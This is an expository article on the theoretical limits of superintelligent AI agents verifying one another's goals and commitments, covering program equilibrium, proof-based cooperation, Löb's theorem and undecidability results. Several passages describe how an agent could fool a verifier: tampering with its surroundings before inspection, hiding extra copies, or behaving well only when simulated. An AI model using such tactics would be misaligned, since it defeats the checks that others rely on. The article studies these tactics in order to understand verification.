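# Theoretical limits on superintelligent agents verifying one another's goals and commitments

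## What agents without a common enforcer must check about each other

Verification between AI agents is the problem of how one AI system can establish what another wants or will do before relying on it. People often handle this problem by turning to someone stronger than both parties. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes reliance on an external authority as one way many human societies enforce promises. Superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly everything, might have no one stronger to turn to. If several existed at once and none could dominate the rest, each would have to judge the others' promises for itself.

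Work on the problem draws on game theory, the study of war, computer science and cryptography. Agents might read each other's code, demand mathematical proofs, study the internals of each other's neural networks, make sacrifices that a dishonest agent would avoid, or run on hardware that reports which program it is running. It is still unknown whether any of these methods would let agents verify commitments using resources worth much less than the resulting cooperation. A commitment is a restriction on an agent's future actions that others can rely on, whatever the agent's goals. A goal is what an agent tries to bring about across situations, as distinct from any single promise or action.

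### The commitment problem

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows in miniature why a commitment can be worth paying for. Two agents, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gains 1 by defecting whatever B does: it gets 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if B defects. B faces the same payoffs, so if each agent chooses sensibly, both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Both know the whole game, and as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out, no amount of better understanding or communication would change this outcome. A conditional commitment would change it, because if A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates, B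 must choose between 2 and 0, and so cooperates. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not help A, since B would defect and take the 3.

A wants B to believe in such a commitment whether or not it exists, because A gets 3 if B believes a false one. B therefore needs evidence. In computer science terms, A is the prover, which wants to be believed, and B is the verifier, which checks. The verifier can make two mistakes. False acceptance is trusting a prover that will defect, which leaves B with −1 when caution would have given 0. False rejection is turning away a prover that would have kept its word, so both agents miss out on the 2 they could have had.

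Political scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when they could avoid the destruction by agreeing beforehand. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would give the winner everything and cost each side $20. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon found two convincing reasons why states might fail to reach such a bargain.

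One cause of war is private information, together with an incentive to misrepresent it. If each state is sure it will win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Sharing what they know could resolve the disagreement, but each does better by sounding stronger or more determined than it is. In Fearon's model, a state that can announce without penalty what it would fight for will always pick the announcement that wins it the most, so its rival learns nothing. For example, on 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia.

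The other reason is inability to commit, which applies even when neither side has private information. Fearon's main case is a rising power. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever, and each values a period at 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but A is growing, and from tomorrow B's chance will be 0.3. War costs B 2, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to B. The best peace A can credibly offer is all of today's prize, worth 1, followed by 0.1 per period, just enough to keep a weakened B from fighting and worth another 0.9 today. B attacks because 5 is more than 1.9. Both would do better with a permanent split of 60 to 40 in B's favour, if A could commit to it. B would get 6 and A would get 4, while war is worth less than 3 to A. In general B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂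 are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. In this example the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02.

In this story, B knows that A will have a reason to ask for more once A is strong, and that nothing A says today can remove that reason. This is true even though the two understand each other perfectly and B does not suspect A of hidden malice.

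Fearon had allowed a third, weaker explanation for war, that some prizes cannot be divided. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that even then there are agreements both sides prefer to war, and that the obstacle is again that they cannot bind themselves to honour one. Powell also traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, and noted that better information sometimes makes war more likely. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

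A world of several powerful AI agents could have both problems. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, compares such a world, in which no system has a decisive advantage and no outside law is strong enough to bind them all, to present international relations. Agents that can copy or improve themselves may be especially prone to the sudden shifts in power that worried Powell. Repetition, the standard solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, does not help when one betrayal can permanently eliminate the victim. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments and legal contracts among the mechanisms that agents could use, but these require a court to enforce the contracts and an escrow holder whom neither side can rob.

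Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that artificial general intelligences could let their counterparts inspect copies of them, or jointly build a new agent to carry out a treaty. People have no equivalent, so they read one another through tone of voice, body language and facial expression, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, and rely on treaties and audits. But Leskelä doubts that AI systems start with an advantage in verifying one another, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to reading each other, whereas two systems that different developers trained by different methods may share very little.

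### Goals, commitments and single actions

A verifier could try to establish any of three things about a prover, and the difficulty varies a great deal between them.

The most ambitious thing to check is the prover's goal. Knowing it would help the verifier predict what the prover will do in situations that no agreement covers, but it may not be enough. In the rising power example, B attacked because it knew exactly what A wanted. Knowing the goal is enough only if the goal gives the prover no reason to break the deal in any situation that might arise, which is a much stronger condition than being broadly friendly.

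A commitment is narrower than a goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B doesn't need to know what A cares about if B can confirm that A will cooperate whenever B does. Most work on programs that read each other is aimed at confirming such commitments.

The narrowest thing to check is a single action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that checks each action separately, without examining the agent's internals or motives. In its example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7. Before each booking or payment, the agency's agent must supply a formal proof that the step complies with the contract. A gatekeeping program called the Airlock carries out the step only if the proof is valid. When the agency's agent tries to book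 a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has a rating of 5, no valid proof exists, so the booking is not made.

This is about as easy as verification gets, and it works against a hostile agent because the Airlock holds the money and the passport, and the agent has no other way to act on them. In effect, the two parties have built a small enforcer for one transaction. That looks feasible for hotel bookings, but it is much harder to imagine two superintelligent agents placing their factories or weapons in such custody. They would still have to verify each other's commitments or goals for whatever they kept outside it.

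### Four claims in one

Suppose a prover sends over its complete program, and the verifier studies it and announces that it has verified the prover. That announcement bundles together four claims:

1. The program shown has the promised property. For instance, it cooperates with every agent that cooperates with it.
2. What the prover showed is a true description. The code, or the weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), match the prover's real program, with nothing altered or left out.
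3. The property will persist. Nobody, the prover included, will rewrite the program before the promise falls due.
4. This program, with no hidden others, is what will act.

Most of the mathematical theory concerns the property claim and takes the rest as given. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out the standard model. Each player submits a program, each program receives the opponent's exact program as input, and the game then runs those same two programs, so true description, persistence and sole control hold by definition.

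Outside the model, these conditions can fail separately. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions code that agents cannot fully inspect and code that changes after inspection. Leskelä describes a simpler trick in which an agent could secretly alter its surroundings before making itself readable, so that an accurate reading of its program misses the part that matters. Clifton's proposal to hand over a copy for inspection has the same gap, because the copy is evidence only if it is faithful and the original has no other, undisclosed copies.

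Cryptography can help with part of this checking. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. If the prover publishes the hash of its program in January, the verifier can confirm in June that the file it is given is the same one. The verifier cannot tell from the hash whether that file controls the prover's machines.

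The four claims must also all be true together. A verifier that is 95 percent sure of each one, given the ones before it, is only about 81 percent sure of all four. Even with a flawless proof of the property claim, it can be no more confident in all four than in the least certain of the other three.

### Five kinds of limit

It is tempting to assume that sufficiently intelligent agents would work all this out. Whether they could depends on what is stopping them.

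Some limits on verification are logical. For example, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever take a particular action, however long the algorithm runs. This limit also applies to a smarter verifier because it still runs an algorithm, though it may be better at recognising the cases where an answer can be found.

Other limits are computational, meaning that a correct method exists but none is fast enough to use. Clifton suggests that the willingness of vast future civilisations to fight might be impossible to summarise, so that the only way to learn it would be to run computationally demanding simulations of them. Leskelä points to the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, yet years of effort had still not given researchers a good grasp of how they produce its behaviour. Greater intelligence probably helps most with this kind of limit, since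 it brings better methods and more computing power. It also helps if the prover does the hard part, because a proof can take a long search to find but be easy to check. Ciliberto and colleagues build their system on that difference. However, a smarter prover is also better at making itself hard to interpret, and greater intelligence cannot produce a fast method for a problem that has none.

Informational limits arise when the evidence does not settle the question. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives a belief about its opponent's code instead of the code itself. This belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. If an honest program and a treacherous one give rise to the same belief, the verifier's program gets the same input in both cases and has to treat them alike. At the extreme, where every opponent produces the same belief,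 the players are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and defect. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation increased with transparency. A more intelligent verifier can extract more from the evidence it has or think of new evidence to ask for, but it cannot distinguish two programs that leave identical traces.

Verification is physically limited because a verifier may be unable to search every place where hardware could hold a second copy of an agent. More intelligence should bring better sensors and hardware that is harder to tamper with, but also better hiding places, and it is unclear whether the verifier or the agent hiding a copy gains more.

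There are also strategic limits, where checking is possible but reveals or costs too much. In Fearon's account, Russia underestimated both Japan's army and its plan before the war of 1904. Japan might have won concessions by convincing the Russians of its strength, but explaining the plan would have made it less likely to succeed. As for cost, Leskelä doubts that the gains from trade would cover the expense of running a large shared system to vet everyone's commitments.

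A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could ease the first difficulty. A prover might publish the hash of a secret program and then prove that the program behind the hash meets some condition. Greater intelligence would presumably help agents design more such tools, but their interests would still conflict. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that general advances in AI may not solve bargaining failures by default. Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its secrets only if the other side has committed not to exploit them. He writes that with this ability, an efficient outcome is always available. But the agent must first be able to verify the other side's commitment.

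## What becomes possible when programs can read each other

Verification would be easiest if each agent had the other's true and complete code and knew that nothing else would act. Game theorists study this best case as the program game described above, in which each player submits a program that reads its opponent's code before acting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player would do better by submitting a different program while the others stay the same.

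A program in this game usually also needs its own code, to predict how the opponent will respond to it. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, points out that this is no obstacle, because programmers know how to write code that reproduces its own text. He also assumes that every program finishes, or is treated as having made a default move, such as defecting, if it doesn't.

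### Cooperating with exact copies

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard and McAfee had the same idea in the 1980s, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

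In the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets −1. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, both get 2. If A switches to any other program, B's CliqueBot defects, and A gets 0 at best. So neither has a reason to switch, and B has verified a conditional commitment just by comparing two files, which takes very little computation.

The same trick supports far more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that lists every payoff some equilibrium can produce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the theorem as follows: a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Feasible means that some combination of strategies produces those payoffs. Individually rational means that each player gets at least its minimax payoff,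 the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 0. To reach a particular outcome, each player submits a program that plays its part in that outcome if all the code is as agreed, and otherwise punishes as harshly as it can.

An equality test is very easy to break. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two equivalent programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of acceptable opponents, but then somebody has to work out in advance which opponents belong on it.

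Looser comparisons of text have a different problem: a program can pass them and still defect. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected.

Superintelligent agents built by different developers would not have identical code. They could agree on one short program and both hand the decision to it, but only if each could be sure that the rest of the other's code would not interfere. Otherwise they need a test based on what a program does instead of how it is written.

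### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues proposed such a test in a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because any program can be encoded as a number.

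FairBot, as first defined, has unlimited time to search for a proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters, so its search always finishes. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

No opponent can exploit DUPOC if DUPOC's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, so whenever DUPOC cooperates, the opponent does too, and DUPOC never ends up with −1. This holds whatever the opponent wants and however intelligent it is, because no opponent can make a sound system prove a false statement.

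For large enough k, DUPOC cooperates with another DUPOC. This is surprising because each cooperates only once it has proved that the other will, which seems to require proving that the other has proved that the first will, and so on forever. A proof of at most k characters has no room for an infinite regress, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% expected defection.

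The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a proof system can prove about itself. For any statement P, if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, the quoted sentence then means that the system will never prove 0 = 1. A system that can prove this can also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same restriction makes it hard for an agent to trust the proofs of a successor, meaning a modified version of itself or a new agent it builds to carry on its work.

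Löb's theorem implies that two DUPOCs will cooperate with each other. Let P be "both programs cooperate". The code is enough to establish that if P has a short enough proof, each program will find that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate itself. Since P is true if it has such a proof, Löb's theorem implies that P does have one, which both programs find, and so they cooperate.

It may still feel as though something has come from nothing. Critch and colleagues outline the argument inside the theorem, which for this case goes roughly as follows:

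1. Construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Putting the two together gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each program finds it and cooperates. So if L has a proof, both programs cooperate.
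4. The conclusion of step 3 is L itself, so the reasoning so far is a proof of L. Since L has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The regress never starts, because L refers to itself once instead of to an endless chain of other proofs.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which makes the argument work for programs that have to stop. The two programs can have different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates when there is a short enough proof that the other will. Barasz and colleagues show that versions with no limit on proof length can even use different proof systems. Cooperation doesn't require certainty either. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, then cooperates with probability q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which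 is 90% if q is 95%.

DUPOC has a mirror image called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though each gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, because the argument above works just as well with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Each therefore finds a proof that the other will defect. Critch and colleagues warn that openness could end cooperation between organisations that have been cooperating mainly because neither understood the other well enough to predict betrayal. They recommend that such organisations adopt a policy closer to DUPOC's before opening their workings to each other.

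Searching through every possible text in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, which would be impractical. But the argument doesn't depend on the search order. Critch and colleagues observe that if each program tries the right proof first, both finish in a tiny fraction of a second. So the prover can find the proof and hand it over.

The larger difficulty is that a short proof may not exist. DUPOC defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. Barasz and colleagues call their own setup artificial, above all because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and say that even the versions with limited proofs might need intractably long computations.

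### Cooperating by simulation

An agent that cannot prove anything about its opponent might still be able to run the opponent's code. The obvious program simulates the opponent and copies its response. If the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with a small change. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at the opponent. The rest of the time, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end, after an average of 9 simulations if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, up to the real game.

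With the payoffs above, if an opponent cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent earns 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p on average. As long as ε is below 2/3, this increases with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. If ε is 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 0.3 on average instead of 2. Oesterheld's program loses 0.1 on average in that case, whereas DUPOC would lose nothing.

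Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program only simulates the earlier rounds, so a betrayal in one of them eliminates nobody.

This approach has a big practical advantage over proofs because it works on programs nobody can interpret, including neural networks. But the verifier needs a copy of the opponent that it can run, and enough computing power to run it several levels deep. The opponent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

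Simulation also becomes harder with three or more players. If each program simulates two others, every simulation starts up to two more, and the number can grow without end. With ε at 0.1, the chance that the process ever finishes is at most 1 in 9. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many imaginary rounds came before the present one, then simulates all the players in those rounds by passing each a shortened version of the sequence. Every simulation is closer to the first round than the program that started it, so the process has to stop. This design recovers the whole folk theorem, except for payoffs that give some player exactly its minimax amount.

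Without shared random numbers, some of those equilibria are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects while the others cooperate takes 14 and leaves them with nothing.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

Two pirates can therefore always limit the third to 9, so by the folk theorem a program equilibrium in which everyone gets 10 must exist. But suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, depending on a random number that stays the same across all the simulations any one opponent runs. Each of the other two then sees a defection only 3/4 of the time, independently of the other, so they both hire the lawyer only 9/16 of the time and the first pirate earns 10.75 on average. Punishing by defecting doesn't work either.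 Cooper and colleagues prove that, given a mild condition about halting, programs that learn about each other only by running each other cannot sustain the equal split in this game.

More intelligent pirates would face the same problem, because each sees only samples of what the others do. A source of random numbers that all three can see would solve it.

### What the machine-checked proofs settled

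Self-referential arguments like these are easy to get wrong, even for experts. Duclaux and colleagues therefore translated the theory into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. The translation includes the bounded version of Löb's theorem for one fully specified proof system. Earlier proofs had assumed that a system can verify its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system and showed that it is sufficient.

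They also found a mistake in work by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues had given as an easy exercise that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. But once its proof limit is large enough, it defects against every opponent. If it finds a proof of the sentence, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true. So the sentence is true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it therefore has one. The program is only a few lines long, yet its designers misjudged what it would do, which shows that having an agent's complete code is not the same as knowing how it will act.

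The best-known open question was what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They also pointed out a flaw in one argument for this, which is that the two programs are mirror images and so should make opposite moves, with DUPOC defecting because nobody can exploit it. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker that the programs use.

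Duclaux and colleagues fixed this gap in the argument by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. They added two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols then turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the mirror argument works. For every proof limit k, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1. The result might not hold for a proof system that treats the two actions differently.

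The outcome is slightly odd because CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, yet neither program can prove within its search limit what the other will do.

### The cost of proving that a search fails

The theory works best in cases such as two DUPOCs, where each program acts because a search succeeds. The problem is harder when one program acts because its search fails, and the other has to prove that the search will fail.

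Barasz and colleagues encountered this when they tried to improve on FairBot, which cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and take the 3. They designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot therefore has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof would fail against the program that always defects. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this because an inconsistent system proves everything, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For this one check, PrudentBot uses a stronger system that adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom.

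When proofs are limited to k characters, there are only finitely many candidates to check, so if a search fails, it is possible in principle to prove that it does. The problem is the length of that proof, which Duclaux and colleagues show cannot always fit within k characters.

When a program's search for a proof of at most k characters fails, there is not always a proof within that limit of what the program does as a result. One example is a program that searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If there were a proof within the limit that it defects, the search would have found it, so no such proof exists.

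This leaves even some simple matches undecided. One program in the library cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, which it identifies by searching for a proof that its opponent has CUPOD's code. This search fails against DUPOC, so the program cooperates. DUPOC would cooperate too if it could prove this, but it has to show, within its limit of k characters, that another search with the same limit fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects even though the other program cooperates.

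Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine all have this difficulty, which the researchers trace to an open question about how many symbols a proof system needs to show that it contains no contradiction of length n or less. It needs at least n raised to some small positive power, but no one knows whether about n symbols are enough.

A verifier could get around this by having a much larger computing budget than the program it is checking, but two equally powerful agents cannot both have that advantage. They would do better to choose commitments that avoid the problem. If A will cooperate once it has proved that B will, B can establish A's cooperation by pointing to a proof that A will find. But if A will cooperate unless it finds something wrong with B, B has to prove that A's search will find nothing, which might take more computation than the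 search itself.

### Choosing among equilibria

Letting programs read each other's code adds cooperative equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than submit one too. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a library of eight programs and found three groups. Both players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. The third group lies between these and contains a symmetric equilibrium in which both players choose their programs at random, cooperate with each other 11/18 of the time and earn 1.5 on average.

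To see which of these might arise in practice, they simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population reached full cooperation with the library of eight, and 97.5% did with a library of ten. These results are encouraging for agents that meet many others and can learn from experience, but less so for two superintelligent agents that each choose a program once, with a great deal at stake and no population to learn from.

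Two agents may both want to avoid mutual defection but disagree about what should replace it. Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 0.8 and the second gets 2.4. Both do better than the 0 from mutual defection, so the folk theorem allows it. But A could submit a program that accepts only this arrangement, with A as the favoured player, and defects against anything else, while B submits one that accepts only the reverse. Each program reads the other perfectly, finds that it is not the one required, and defects.

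Barasz and colleagues left this problem open. They write that the natural equivalents of FairBot for other games turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining game, and give no guidance on how to resolve it. However intelligent an agent is, it cannot work out the best program to submit, because no program is best against every opponent. For any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Two agents have to agree on a deal before they can use their code to hold each other to it.

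## Undecidability, and programs built to be checked

Duclaux and colleagues could not settle every pairing, even among programs only a few lines long, and a superintelligent agent's program would be enormously larger. No amount of intelligence or computing power can give an agent dealing with it the ideal tool, a universal promise-checker that always determines correctly whether any given program will keep any given promise.

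### Why no checker works on every program

The obstacle is a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

For promises, the proof is short. It starts from Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose the promise is never to defect in a game that goes on indefinitely. Take any program M and build an agent that does the following in each round:

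1. Run M for one more step.
2. If M has not stopped yet, cooperate.
3. If M has stopped, defect.

This agent keeps its promise if and only if M runs forever. Checking the agent with a universal promise-checker would therefore reveal whether M stops. Turing showed that no method can determine this for every program, so a universal promise-checker cannot exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues give a more direct argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). For any checker, an adversary can write an agent that runs the checker on the agent's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction the checker makes about that agent is wrong.

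B can more easily establish that an agent will break such a promise than that it will keep it. Running the agent for long enough will reveal any defection, but running an honest agent only shows that it hasn't defected yet. B could also search for a proof of honesty, but some honest agents have no such proof. If every honest agent had one, B could run the agent and search for a proof at the same time, one of the two would eventually finish, and B would have solved the halting problem.

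For example, an agent might search through every possible proof in Peano Arithmetic and defect only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, this agent will never defect. But Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that the agent never defects, because it cannot prove its own consistency. B could use a stronger proof system, as PrudentBot does, but the same problem would arise with an agent that searches the stronger system for a contradiction.

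### From Rice's theorem to unverifiable alignment

Several papers apply these results to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Melo and colleagues represent the designers' wishes as a judge, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if the judge returns true for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every system whether it is aligned.

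That conclusion is correct, but the proof sketch has a small gap. Its program does nothing until M stops, so if M runs forever, the program produces no output, and it is unclear whether the judge should count that as alignment. An agent that keeps acting while M runs, like the one above, avoids the problem.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues for a much stronger conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that no algorithm for certifying highly capable AI can approve every safe system, approve no unsafe ones and finish in a reasonable time. He reasons that Rice's theorem applies to a general intelligence because it must be able to carry out any computation. He also argues that any formal system strong enough to describe such an intelligence must contain Peano Arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem some true statements about safety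 have no proof.

This is true of systems in general, but B usually wants to know about one agent. Undecidability applies only to infinite collections of questions. For one agent and one promise, the answer is yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. Rice's theorem does not prevent B from working out which. Gödel's theorem shows that some true statements have no proof, but the statement B cares about may not be one of them. An agent that can carry out any computation is not necessarily hard to check either. A computer with no network connection can run any program, and nobody has to analyse the program to know that it will not send an email.

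A verifier can also give up one of Gumbau Mezquita's three requirements. If B insists on never trusting a bad agent and on finishing in time, it must turn away some good ones. The amount of cooperation B loses this way depends on which agents it meets. An agent that wants B's trust can find out what B is able to check and adopt a design that passes.

Melo and colleagues recommend designing AI systems this way, starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that need no further checking. Their simplest example runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. This works for any system that is guaranteed to finish computing its output. A language model always finishes computing each word, but an agent that calls the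 model repeatedly might never stop, so they suggest adding a counter that forces it to stop.

It is harder to say what an agent would give up by being checkable. A filter makes an agent less useful whenever it replaces a good answer with a default. An agent whose abilities come from a huge trained neural network might not know how to rewrite itself as a program with a proof, even if it wanted to.

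### Finite machines can still be too hard to check

Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's result does not strictly apply to them. A machine with finitely many states must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Similarly, if an AI system takes inputs of L bits and always finishes, a verifier can test all 2ᴸ possible inputs.

This makes the problem solvable in principle, but rarely in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest that about 2⁸⁰ steps might be a tractable limit, but a machine with one megabit of memory has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states. They add that checking a computer exhaustively takes a much bigger computer, so two equally powerful agents could not check each other this way.

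Gumbau Mezquita objects to the finite approach on different grounds. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no general method can certify safety across all possible finite machines. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any single finite machine, which is enough for B unless A can later turn itself into a different machine.

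For one finite machine, then, the limit is computational. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, which places it in a large class of problems with no known fast solution. A construction like the one for the halting problem shows why exact checking is hard. For any logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, we can build an agent that reads an n-bit message and defects exactly when the message makes the formula true. The agent is honest if and only if no message makes the formula true, and every known method for determining this takes exponential time on some formulas. With n = 300, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible messages, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

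Here too, honesty is harder to prove than dishonesty. One bad message is enough to expose a dishonest agent, but most computer scientists believe that some honest agents of this kind have no short proof of their honesty. Such an agent might be willing to reveal everything about itself and still be unable to produce a proof short enough for anyone to read.

Yao concludes that verifying a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. He assumes that more capable systems can represent more complicated rules, and that a verifier needs a guarantee for every possible input. These assumptions are reasonable, but they show only that some possible systems would be that hard to check. An agent that could have encoded its behaviour in a formula too complex to verify may not have done so.

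Similar results hold for the neural networks that modern AI uses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Each unit in such a network is either on or off, and the network is easy to analyse once you know which units are on, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Großmann also cites a 2026 result about a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Verifying simple properties of these simplified transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

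More intelligence might help verify ReLU networks, if fast algorithms for NP-complete problems exist and nobody has found them yet. It cannot help in the same way with EXPSPACE-complete problems, which provably have no fast general solution. But as Großmann points out, these are all worst-case results, and restricted systems or properties may be much easier to verify.

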